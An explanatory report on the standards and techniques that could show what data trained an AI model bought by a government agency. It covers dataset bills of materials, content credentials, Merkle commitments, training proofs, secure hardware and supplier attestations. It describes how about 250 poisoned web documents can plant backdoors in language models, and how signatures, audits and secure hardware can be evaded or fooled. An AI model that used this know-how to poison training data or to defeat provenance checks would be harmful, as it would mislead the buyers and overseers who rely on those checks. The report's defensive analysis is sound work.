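SPDX began as a way to record software licences, and the dataset profile reflects this. SPDX's *Dataset*, the reference page for the profile, lists two conformance rules of its own. Each dataset must have exactly one declared licence and exactly one licence that the bill's author concluded was correct. The profile has no matching rule for the hash or the collection process, which matter more for poisoning.

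Some of the required fields suit a web corpus badly. SPDX allows only one originator per dataset, so whoever completes the record has to credit a collection of text by millions of writers to the person or organization that assembled it. SPDX also requires a download location, even if nobody outside the firm can download the corpus. The optional description of how the developer collected the data is free text. A program can check that this field is filled in, but "web crawling" would pass that check just as a list of sources would.

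CycloneDX is broadly similar. It lists a dataset as a component of type "data", and a model's entry can point to the datasets behind it. Friedman and Leiserson say both projects have made significant progress in encoding such information, but that its practical use is still at an early stage, partly because software cannot easily process every kind of entry. They also mention the Trustable AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), a British effort from a working group of the trade association TechWorks.

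The formats are still changing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, February 2026) presents a trial release with revised AI and dataset profiles and 76 relationship types between items, up from 59. SPDX has warned that it may alter or drop some features before the final version. A draft revision of the ISO standard based on SPDX also includes AI and dataset profiles. A government that wrote a particular version into its contracts today might soon have to amend them.

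### Lists of addresses and records of documents

SPDX has a standard value for datasets whose provider does not distribute the data. Users have to reassemble such a dataset from the web, typically with a script from the provider. The image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied are of this kind.

A list of web addresses doesn't show what a developer downloaded, because the text at an address can change. Two firms that run the same script a year apart may get different text from the same address, and their bills may not show the difference unless they include hashes of the downloaded files. Even if the developer in the example gave the agency all one billion addresses, the agency might still be unable to establish what text the model was trained on.

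An address is more useful with the name of the Common Crawl snapshot that holds the page. A thorough record would also include the other provenance details for each document and a hash of the text used in training. At 200 bytes per document, the record for the example would fill 200 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the size of the text. A developer can easily store that, but it is far too large for a document meant for purchasing staff, so the bill could link to it instead.

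A list of web domains, with the number of pages from each, would be much shorter than a record of individual documents, and an investigator could use it to check for pages from a newly exposed propaganda network. It would not help the investigator find a poisoned comment on a newspaper's site, which would require the record of individual documents and probably the text as well.

The level of detail also determines whether a bill can help after a poisoning attack. On its introductory page about dataset bills, SPDX suggests that they help investigators understand how such an attack happened and identify those responsible. This is plausible if the bill links to a record of each document. The example entry gives the source only as web crawling, so it would not help an investigator find the poisoned pages or the person who planted them.

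### How well people fill in the fields

Even simple fields are often blank or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing for more than 70% of the datasets and that error rates exceeded 50%. A licence is much easier to record than the sources of a billion web pages, because a dataset's creator has often stated it somewhere.

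Commercial developers also choose to disclose little. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score leading developers on what they make public. The average score was 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed some of the questions and added companies between the two years, so the drop may not be purely a change in behaviour. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

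Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so information about its origins will often be missing for the models that customers use most. They would keep the fields in the bill anyway and have whoever fills it in mark each gap as a "known unknown". That would at least show buyers what they don't know, and they hope that visible gaps in a widely used document would push developers towards disclosure.

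CISA and its partners want SBOM authors to show whether a blank field means that they do not have the information or that they are withholding it. SPDX's standard value for an unstated licence does not make this distinction. An author may use it after failing to find the licence, without having looked for it, or when deliberately withholding it, and readers should infer nothing from it under the SPDX specification. A dataset's entry can therefore satisfy both licence rules without naming a licence.

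In the example, the agency's next step would depend on whether the developer had lost track of its sources or was keeping them secret. No contract could recover lost information, but if the developer was withholding it, the agency might get it by offering confidentiality or threatening to buy from someone else.

The bill's author may also know little about the data. The G7 group records the author separately from each model's producer because they can be different organisations. The agency would probably get its bill from the supplier, which would copy the dataset entries from whatever the developer had published. The supplier's signature would then add no evidence about the training data.

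The G7 group has an element called generation context for recording when the author produced a bill, which can be useful to buyers. For an SBOM, the author can state whether this was before, during or after the step that turns source code into a working program. The equivalent for training data would be to state whether the developer recorded the sources while collecting the data or reconstructed them later. The group's examples all concern software, so a developer would have to apply the element to data on its own initiative.

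### A shorter list and a clause for contracts

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AI bills of materials in the long run, and Friedman led work on SBOMs at the Commerce Department and CISA for years, but both criticise the G7's list. (They put it at 48 elements, although the published lists add up to 50.) They argue that minimum elements should set a floor, and that a list with no mandatory elements cannot do so. They also find some elements too open-ended to use consistently. "Security controls", for instance, covers everything from encryption to physical protection, so two suppliers could give honest answers that no program could compare.

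They also object that the agencies built the list without broad input from outside government. The 2021 SBOM fields drew on an open process with software firms, security researchers and open-source developers. Friedman is obviously attached to that method. Still, the dataset cluster supports the complaint about open-ended elements, because a single provenance element has to hold the sources, collection method, creator, processing steps and labelling.

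For datasets, their memo proposes nine items that they consider a realistic starting point:

- name
- version or date
- location, or a note that the source is private
- a hash or equivalent
- sensitivity
- licence
- the supplier from whom the AI firm got the data
- the creator of the dataset
- links to supporting documents

This list adds the version information missing from the G7's and distinguishes a dataset's creator from the firm that passed it on. Friedman and Leiserson describe four more items as often important but hard to standardise: the dataset's underlying sources, the earlier datasets it derives from, its country of origin and its processing history.

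Someone investigating poisoned text would most need three of those four: the sources, the earlier datasets and the processing history. With only the nine basic items, the agency would know which corpus the developer used and whom to ask about it, but little more about where the documents came from than it had already learned from the table of G7 elements.

The memo recommends that governments work on two tracks at once. On the first, an official would have 540 days to settle the minimum elements of a bill of materials with a working group from industry, academia and civil society. They would have to consider 21 fields, 12 of them about datasets. The official would then have another 180 days to get the purchasing rules changed so that every contract for an AI system included a bill of materials. The whole process could take almost two years. Friedman and Leiserson think that requiring bills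 before agreeing on their contents would lead to incompatible documents and opposition from industry. The US Army has already withdrawn one plan to ask for AI bills of materials.

On the second track, agencies could add a clause to contracts straight away. It would require the contractor to keep an inventory of every component in the system, including models and datasets, in enough detail to assess promptly whether a newly discovered problem affected the system. Customers could send the contractor warnings about new risks or ask whether the system contained a particular component, but the contractor would not have to hand over the inventory. Friedman and Leiserson cite as a precedent the payment card industry's security standard, which requires firms to keep an inventory of software components without prescribing a format.

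In the example, this clause would bind the supplier, which has never seen the billion documents. If investigators named a new propaganda network, the agency could require an assessment from the supplier, which would have to ask the cloud company, which would have to ask the developer. If the developer had no record of individual documents, or had one but refused to search it, the supplier could only report that it did not know. The agency would do better to ask before signing, while it could still choose a supplier whose developer could answer.

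Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the clause gives the customer only the contractor's word that the inventory exists and is good enough. They also concede that self-attestation against deliberately vague requirements may not give firms enough reason to collect and keep the data. They therefore treat private inventories as a first stage and want governments to set a timetable for suppliers to start handing over the bills of materials.

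## Content provenance standards and web data

A dataset bill of materials describes a collection after a developer has assembled it. Content provenance standards apply earlier, when someone takes a photograph or publishes an article, and attach a signed record to each item. If most web pages carried such records, a developer could check who signed a document instead of relying on its web address.

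The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies formed in 2021 to combat misleading material online. Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its members. C2PA designed its signed records, called Content Credentials, for human viewers, so vetting training data is a secondary use.

### How a Content Credential works

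Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about pension rules and signs it. Under version 2.3 of the specification from C2PA (2026), the process has six steps:

1. The newspaper's publishing software writes down statements about the article, such as when someone created it and what edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the article and adds it to the record, so that the record fits only that article.
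3. It gathers the statements and the hash into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to the signer. Secure websites use the same technology, as C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper.
5. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts.
6. A reader's software checks the signature, traces the certificate to an authority on the list, recomputes the hash and displays the statements.

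An editor who makes a legitimate change can sign a new record that refers to the old one, so the records form a history of changes. The signer can also add a timestamp from an outside service to show that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

None of these steps tests whether the statements are true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

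The certificate may not name the newspaper. According to IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a presentation by the news industry's technical standards body, the core standard has covered only hardware and software since version 2.0, released in January 2024. A spin-off, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), is developing a statement that lets a named person or organisation also sign. Without it, a developer might learn which publishing software produced the article but not who used it.

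The checks are also less dependable than the design suggests. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA standard and the programs that read credentials. The standard does not require programs to check whether a certificate has been revoked, for instance because its key was stolen, and some certified programs accepted revoked certificates. Certified programs sometimes disagreed about the same image, and an attacker could replace a timestamp without detection.

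Some credentials had expired. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. This matters for training data because developers use crawls that go back many years. The team, which included an NSA researcher, advised against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence.

### Text, web pages and "do not train" labels

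An image file has room for metadata, but a paragraph that someone copies from a web page leaves its file behind. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, Canada and Britain, described text as the least tested medium. Support has improved since then. Version 2.4, from April 2026, has three methods for text, as the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* sets out. The signer can put the record:

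- in a web page's code, either in full or as a link to a separate file
- in a comment or header, in formats such as Markdown or program code
- in the text itself, as invisible characters that survive copying and pasting

The standard is less helpful to a publisher who wants to keep an article out of AI training. The NSA and its partners reported that creators could add a "do not train" tag, but C2PA (2026) has since clarified that its specification contains no such statement and that the matter is out of scope. The tag was part of version 1.4 of the specification but now belongs to CAWG, whose version of the tag can declare that training is allowed, restricted or forbidden.

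Hardly anyone uses the tag. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a tally covering 502 news publishers, found it at only one, IPTC itself. By comparison, about a third of the news outlets in the crawler study mentioned earlier used crawler instructions to ask OpenAI not to collect their pages for training. These instructions don't depend on metadata surviving inside each item.

### One signed article in a crawl

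If the developer in the example processes web pages much as the Olmo team did, what happens to the newspaper's credential depends on where the newspaper put the record.

| Step | Record in the page's code | Record in invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Saved with the page, unless the page only links to it | Saved with the page |
| Extraction to plain text | Lost with the rest of the code | May survive, depending on the program |
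| Removal of duplicates | Already gone | Makes the article's hash differ from that of an unsigned copy |
| Tokenisation | Already gone | Turns into meaningless tokens, if it is still there |

The invisible characters last longer, but they could do more harm than good. A record of a few thousand bytes would add thousands of characters to an article of perhaps 1,000 tokens, and might take up more tokens than the article itself. A filter for stray symbols might then discard the whole article, so by signing it the newspaper could keep it out of the training set.

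Removing duplicates can also discard the signed copy of an article. If another site republished the article without the record, the exact-duplicate check would keep both texts. The near-duplicate check would probably catch them, but the Olmo team's rule could keep the unsigned copy.

Even a record that survives extraction may fail verification. If the newspaper signed the whole page, the hash covers menus and code that the extraction program has removed. If it signed only the article, the text would no longer match the hash after repeated passages were cut.

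The developer therefore has to verify the credential on the original page before extracting the text, and enter the result in its own provenance record for that document. The entry could give the signer, the date of the check, the outcome and a hash of the extracted text. Common Crawl keeps the original pages, so the developer could check only those behind the one billion documents it selected, rather than all 80 billion crawled pages. An agency that wants to know whether Content Credentials influenced the choice of data should ask whether the developer verified and recorded them.

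### How much content carries credentials

Most web pages would have no provenance data to verify. Every month, IPTC checks the main photographs on recent articles from news publishers around the world. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, had Content Credentials on 1 November 2026, more than double the 0.22% share in July.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 signed images from the July run were valid. Of the other two, one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a content delivery network recompresses an image, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other signer, so the credentials on news sites, which are few, may often identify AI-generated pictures rather than photojournalism.

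These figures are for images, where the technology is most mature. The share of signed articles is probably even lower, because C2PA did not announce support for plain text documents until early 2026.

Measuring how often websites strip credentials is harder. IPTC's *About Metawatch* reports that 89.3% of the images it sampled in September 2026 had no embedded metadata, compared with 80% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. IPTC looks only at lead photographs, which are the most likely to keep their metadata, so the difference in method probably doesn't explain the rise. But IPTC usually cannot tell whether a site removed the metadata or the image never had any.

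Social media platforms handle provenance signals inconsistently. In March 2026 the news outlet Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. These rates don't directly measure how often platforms strip credentials, because a platform may read a credential without showing a label, and some of the files seem to have had no credential to begin with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that screenshots, re-encoding and most methods of uploading remove credentials.

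### Training only on signed sources

A government could still require developers to train only on text with a valid signature, and hope that this would lead publishers to start signing. This would give some protection against poisoning. An attacker who bought the newspaper's expired domain could alter the pension article but would not have the newspaper's key, so the altered version would fail verification or show a different signer.

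Signatures might also help with poisoned comments like those Graf and colleagues tested. If the newspaper signed only the article, a developer could keep the signed part and drop the rest. But if its software signed the whole page, the poisoned comment would get the newspaper's signature too.

The rule would not stop an attacker who signs. Someone who sets up a pension website to plant a backdoor can sign every page, and every check will succeed. A valid signature may not be hard to get, since the core standard certifies products rather than authors. Apart from IPTC, the signers in the July sample were OpenAI, Adobe and Canva, all of which make tools the public can use. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but one of Adobe's checking tools kept reporting the signature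 as valid.

Supporters of signing can reply that a named identity, of the kind CAWG is developing, makes an attack harder. How much harder depends on how many documents developers accept from each signer. If they accept any number, an attacker needs only one identity for all 250 poisoned documents. If they accept at most ten from a signer with no track record, the attacker needs at least 25 identities, and more to make up for documents that the filters discard. That would deter an amateur but be a smaller obstacle for a state, since the Pravda network already ran more than 190 websites.

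Developers can also exclude a source once someone has exposed it. This doesn't require signatures: the TildeOpen developers removed the Pravda network's domains. But a domain list misses text that has moved to a new site, whereas a signature can still identify the text's author if the copy keeps the credential. To use signatures this way, the developer must have recorded the signers before extraction and must check for revoked certificates itself. Exclusion also helps only future models, because a model already trained on the poisoned text remains affected unless the developer retrains or repairs it.

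However, the rule would also exclude nearly all of the web. If articles carried credentials as often as news photographs did in November, about 5.4 million of the example's one billion documents would remain. They would contain about 5.4 billion tokens, less than the smallest training set that Souly and colleagues used. An attacker would probably still need only about 250 poisoned documents, which would be a much larger share of this smaller dataset.

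The remaining documents also would not be a fair sample, because publishers with money and technical staff would sign first, and the older web would be missing unless its owners went back and signed it. The NSA and its partners warn that a lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may withhold it for privacy or other legitimate reasons.

Requiring signatures makes more sense for a small set of sources whose identity is very important. *Content Credentials*, from Britain's Government Communications, announced a trial of the technology on government content in October 2026. If pension authorities signed their guidance, the supplier in the example could have the assistant's search function rely on signed official pages for questions about pensions. That would not remove a backdoor from the base model, but staff could catch false statements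 about the rules more easily by comparing the assistant's answers with the signed guidance.

### Labels for whole datasets

A developer can ask for documentation from the few firms that supply its datasets, but it cannot make millions of web authors sign their pages. The Data Provenance Standards, from the industry group Data & Trust Alliance, provide a common label for this documentation. Version 1.0.0 has 22 fields: 8 on the data's source, 6 on its provenance and 8 on its use, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of a demonstration site.

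The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* groups the contents into eight areas. The table shows how a data firm might fill in each area for 20,000 sample letters and replies that the supplier buys to tune its assistant.

| Area | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Written by the data firm's contractors |
| Lineage | Reviewers corrected errors and removed names |
| Legal rights | Licensed to the supplier for commercial use |
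| Privacy and protection | No personal data; for internal use only |
| Recency | Written between January and March 2026 |
| Data type | Text, one fifth of it drafted by a language model |
| Intended use | Tuning assistants that answer letters |
| Restrictions | No resale |

Much of this overlaps with the G7's dataset elements, but the label adds a date and the data's suitable uses. The label also fits a purchased tuning set much better than a web crawl, because the data firm knows who its contractors are and could trace a bad example to one of them.

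None of the eight areas covers a search for malicious content, so a contractor could slip in poisoned examples without changing a single entry.

IBM, which helped create the standards, has tested them in its process for clearing datasets. OASIS Open, a standards body, has set up a technical committee to develop them further, with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. The committee plans to extend the labels to individual databases, tables and columns. The eight areas do not include a hash of the dataset, so a supplier that adopts the standards now should also ask the data firm for one to confirm that the label belongs to the file it received.

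## Tying a data record to the trained model

A bill of materials doesn't show that the model an agency is buying was trained on the data it describes. The developer in the example could hand over an accurate record of its one billion documents after training the model on those documents plus ten million others, or on a different collection. Several techniques are meant to link the record to the model. The least demanding only stop a developer from changing its account of the data later, while the more demanding ones produce evidence about the training run itself.

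### Committing to a billion documents

A commitment is a short value that a developer publishes to lock in its choice of data without revealing the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) is one of several recent proposals that use commitments to prove where a language model's data came from. The paper describes a commitment as binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly switch to different data after publishing the commitment.

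For a large set of documents, the usual commitment is a Merkle tree. Write H for a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ for joining two values end to end. With four documents, d₁ to d₄, the developer computes:

- a hash of each document: h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)
- a hash of each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- the root: H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The developer publishes only the 32-byte root. To prove later that d₃ was in the set, it supplies d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can then hash d₃, combine the result with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and check whether this gives the published root.

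Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for n documents needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For the one billion documents in the example, log₂ n is about 29.9, so a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A list of all the document hashes takes 32 gigabytes.

The root can cover more than the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each training example together with its source, licence and processing details, so a developer could not later claim a different source. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which uses audio data, the training program recomputes the root before loading anything and stops if it has changed. In the example, that check would catch an insider who swapped documents after the developer had committed to them.

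Proving that a document is absent from the corpus is harder than proving that it is present. Suppose the agency asks whether the corpus contains a page from a newly exposed propaganda site. If it does, a cooperative developer can show this with a 960-byte proof. If the developer says it doesn't, an ordinary Merkle tree gives the agency no quick way to check. The developer could sort the document hashes and show the two adjacent hashes between which the missing one would fall. But someone would first have to confirm that the whole tree was sorted, and the search would miss a slightly different copy of the page.

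A Merkle root also doesn't show what the developer did with the documents. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses a Merkle tree to work out what training documents are worth, acknowledges that the tree establishes the integrity of the records but doesn't prove that the model was trained correctly.

### Build records and model signatures

Software firms have a similar problem when they want to show that a program came from particular source code. Many use in-toto, a format for signed statements about files, which are identified by their hashes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) builds on this format to record how a firm made a program. SLSA was not designed for AI training, but its main fields could describe the example model.

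| SLSA field | Possible entry for the base model |
|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished weights |
| Build type | The developer's pretraining procedure |
| External parameters | Settings that staff chose, including the name of the corpus |
| Resolved dependencies | Merkle root of the corpus, hashes of the training code |
| Builder | The computing platform that ran the job |
| Metadata | Start and finish times |

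The platform produces this record, so an employee who wanted to hide an extra dataset would have to get around the platform as well as their colleagues. SLSA has three levels for building software, and the higher levels require a platform that is harder to tamper with.

Even SLSA's top level leaves a large gap for training data. It requires the external parameters to be complete, but the list of dependencies need only be a "best effort". A record could omit a dataset that the training code fetched while running and still conform. SLSA also states that it has no solution for a malicious maker of closed-source software. It mainly helps honest developers protect themselves and their customers against insiders and intruders.

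*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation for signing finished models. The signing program hashes every file in a model, such as the weights, settings and vocabulary, and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

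A customer who checks a signature of this kind can detect substituted weights. CoSAI advises developers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication. The signed list can also include dataset files, but this would show only that one signer vouched for both the data and the weights, not that the developer had trained the model on that data. Maruseac and colleagues named training data sources among the information they hoped to add, and in September 2025 CoSAI still described signed provenance statements as a feature for future releases.

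### Rerunning parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a model's weights. Cryptographic proofs were too slow for this, so the paper proposes a set of statistical checks.

An auditor could in principle repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. In their scheme, the developer instead hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The checks work as follows:

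1. Before training, the developer hashes the entire dataset together with a random number. The result determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would give a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the finished model.
2. The auditor tests how well the checkpoints predict a 1% sample of the documents, compared with text that the developer kept out of training. Models predict a document best just after training on it, so the improvement should appear at the checkpoint where the developer claims to have used that document.
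3. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. The auditor reruns a few stretches of training, including any suspicious ones, and compares the results with the developer's next checkpoint. The match need not be exact, because computing hardware introduces small random differences.

The first two checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and the reruns add to that. The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also confirmed the memorisation effect in published models with up to one billion parameters.

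The checks caught a simulated developer who joined checkpoints from two different runs, one who fabricated checkpoints by averaging others, and one who skipped part of the declared data. They also caught undeclared data in a single stretch of training when it amounted to 5% extra code or 50% extra web text.

Poisoning takes far less than 5% of the data in a stretch of the GPT-2 run. Each stretch covered about 490 million tokens, so 5% is nearly 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained roughly a sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect small additions of data or inserted backdoors.

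The auditor also needs hardware that can reproduce part of the training run, and access to the data, weights and code, which many developers treat as trade secrets. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use in the last stages of tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the developer cannot fix the data in advance.

*OVIG* (2026) continues the research on partial reruns. In its scheme, whoever commissions the training first publishes the rules for the run and the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting model. A committee can then work out which data the training firm should have used at each step and rerun parts of the job.

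### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program when it starts and signs a report containing that hash. A customer who knows the expected hash and trusts the chip maker can tell which program ran. If that program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces, the signed report links the data to the weights.

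Developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), but until recently only ordinary processors had this feature. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training large models entirely inside such an environment is often impractical. It proposes running the heavy computation on an unprotected GPU while a protected processor recomputes random samples of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes a similar approach to tuning, with protected processors recomputing selected parts when a customer asks. Such spot checks may miss a small amount of cheating.

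Newer GPUs also have protected modes. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used one of these GPUs, NVIDIA's H100, with a protected Intel processor to produce signed reports about training. Their main difficulty was that a large dataset has to stay on an ordinary disk, where somebody could change a document after the program had hashed it. Their program therefore hashes each document as it reads it. Training software usually reads documents in random order, so the program combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result for any order.

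Training GPT-2 took 425 minutes with these measurements and 401 without. When the dataset was small enough to load into protected memory all at once, the extra time was negligible. Tuning existing models with up to 8 billion parameters took at most about 2% longer. These figures compare two runs on the same secure hardware, so they exclude any slowdown from the hardware itself.

At their rate of about 2.4 milliseconds per document, hashing the example's one billion documents would keep a single processor core busy for four weeks, but a developer could easily divide the work among many cores. The same system can also sign a report that a given filtering program turned one dataset into another, so the developer could link the raw crawl to the filtered corpus and that corpus to the model. An earlier system, *Atlas* (2025), builds a similar chain of signed records across the stages of development,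 but according to Chantasantitam and colleagues it does not cover work done on GPUs.

The size of commercial training runs is a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that secure hardware was better suited to checks on a single GPU than to frontier training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of processors. That conclusion is partly out of date, because NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs in the same system, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. But Chantasantitam and colleagues used a single GPU and left proofs of training across many machines to future work.

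Their security analysis also assumes that nobody physically attacks the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone places a device between a memory module and its slot to extract secrets from the protected area. It notes that well-guarded data centres are more resistant to such attacks. That is reassuring if the agency's doubts concern the developer and an independent cloud company owns the machines. But a developer that trains in its own data centre controls who has physical access to them.

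### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a simpler kind of model, formally defines a zero-knowledge proof of training. The developer commits to a dataset D and a model M, then proves that M = Train(D) for an agreed training procedure without showing the customer either one. The customer has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip maker, and no auditor needs access to trade secrets.

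The difficulty is computing time, because the proof has to cover every calculation in every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the published performance of earlier systems. One, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take six months to prove, and GPT-2 is about 12 times as large as that image model. Other designs may be much faster. *VeriLoRA* (2025) credits a system called zkDL with producing a proof in under a minute for image models with tens of millions of parameters. All of these models are far smaller than the ones governments buy.

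Tuning is easier to prove, because a developer can adjust a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *VeriLoRA* is a system for proving this kind of tuning, and its developers call it the first such system. A supplier that tuned the example's base model on 20,000 letters might one day use such a proof to show that it had used only those letters. The proof would not cover the billion documents used to train the base model.

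Liang and colleagues' own system works with much larger language models, but it instead proves how well a model predicts a test text. The developer commits to the model's finished weights, the auditor then picks the text, and the developer produces the proof for the committed model. They added up the times of the separate operations to estimate that each proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

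Buyers could easily misread this result, since zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is not a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. An auditor could use the certificate to look for signs that the model had memorised a particular document, but would need to have that document already.

The table compares the four approaches that come with measurements.

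| Approach | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reruns (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters for the full method | 1.3% of the training computation, plus reruns | An auditor who can see everything |
| Secure hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 124 million parameters from scratch, 8 billion for tuning | Up to about 6% more time | Intel, NVIDIA and whoever guards the machines |
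| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (Kaizen) | 10.1 million parameters, for images | 882 seconds per step | The mathematics and the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | About 131 seconds per test | The mathematics and the software; shows nothing about the training data |

No system here has produced full evidence for a general-purpose model trained from scratch at anything near commercial scale. Secure hardware looks closest, because it adds little overhead and mainly needs to be extended to many machines. An agency could reasonably ask for it today for a modest tuning run, but probably not for a base model.

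### Models behind a remote interface

Suppose the developer in the example had a perfect proof that weights with a certain hash came from the declared corpus. The agency still could not tell whether its assistant used those weights, because the supplier only rents access to the model and has no file to hash. Liang and colleagues point out that a remote service might secretly run a cheaper or weaker model than the one it advertises.

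Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can use secure hardware to sign a report containing the hashes of the question, the model and the answer. The supplier could check that the model's hash in this report matched the one in the training report. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system added about 29 seconds both to a single question (from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds) and to a session of 50 questions (from 227 to 256 seconds). Most of this delay probably comes from hashing the model, which the system needs to do only once per session.

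Running a model in secure hardware adds fairly little computing overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by under 7%, with a slowdown close to zero for larger models. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a committed model produced a given answer.

The two hashes may differ for innocent reasons. Cloud companies often run a compressed copy of a model, with its parameters rounded to save memory, and this copy has a different hash. Someone would then need to prove that the copy came from the original. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also sign a report of the compression, which added less than a minute for the 8-billion-parameter model. Every update to the model would need a new set of reports.

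In the example, only the cloud company can produce the reports about answers, and only the developer can produce the one about training. The agency has no contract with either, so it would have to ask the supplier to obtain and check the reports. The supplier might find that the cloud company doesn't offer them.

### A valid proof for a poisoned corpus

None of these techniques tests whether the documents are harmful. If the corpus contained planted pages when the developer hashed it, the Merkle root would cover them like any other page, and the secure processor would correctly report that the training program had read them. A zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, because M = Train(D) is true whether or not D contains a backdoor. An auditor who reran the entire training process would reproduce the backdoor.

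These techniques mainly help with two of the six routes for poisoning a model, tampering inside the developer's systems and substituting the weights. When an attacker publishes poisoned text openly, the techniques help only after someone has exposed the text. The developer could then prove that a particular page was used to train the model.

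## What a supplier's signed statement commits it to

No developer can yet prove by technical means what data a large base model was trained on, so an agency mostly has to rely on a signed statement. The statement's value depends on its wording and on what happens if it is false.

### The parts of an attestation

The US government's Secure Software Development Attestation Form is a useful model, although it covers ordinary software. Firms used it from 2024 to declare that they followed secure practices. *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations* (Higgins and Bradley, 2024) reproduced it for staff at the Department of Commerce. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, must sign the form and identify the product. Firms that file by email also put the version and date in the file name. Wilfully false answers may be a crime.

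An attestation about training data needs the same parts and a few more. The table shows weak and strong versions for the example purchase.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | The supplier's sales manager | An officer of the developer who can bind the company; the supplier signs separately for its own tuning data |
| Subject | "Our AI models" | One model version, with the hash of its weights and the Merkle root of its training data |
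| Knowledge | Not stated | What the data team knows after a search that the statement describes |
| Evidence | None | Filtering logs, test results and a record of each document, open to an auditor |
| Renewal | None | At every change to the training data, and promptly if the developer learns of a problem |
| Remedy | Whatever the general law provides | Notice, a replacement model at no charge and the right to end the contract |

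Who signs matters most in a long supply chain, because a supplier that signs alone can honestly report only what the developer told it.

Deciding when an attestation must be renewed is also harder for AI than for ordinary software. The federal software rules required a new attestation after a major version change, such as from 2.5 to 3.0. But a developer could retrain its model on a new web crawl and call the result 2.6, so a buyer would do better to tie renewal to changes in the training data than to the version number.

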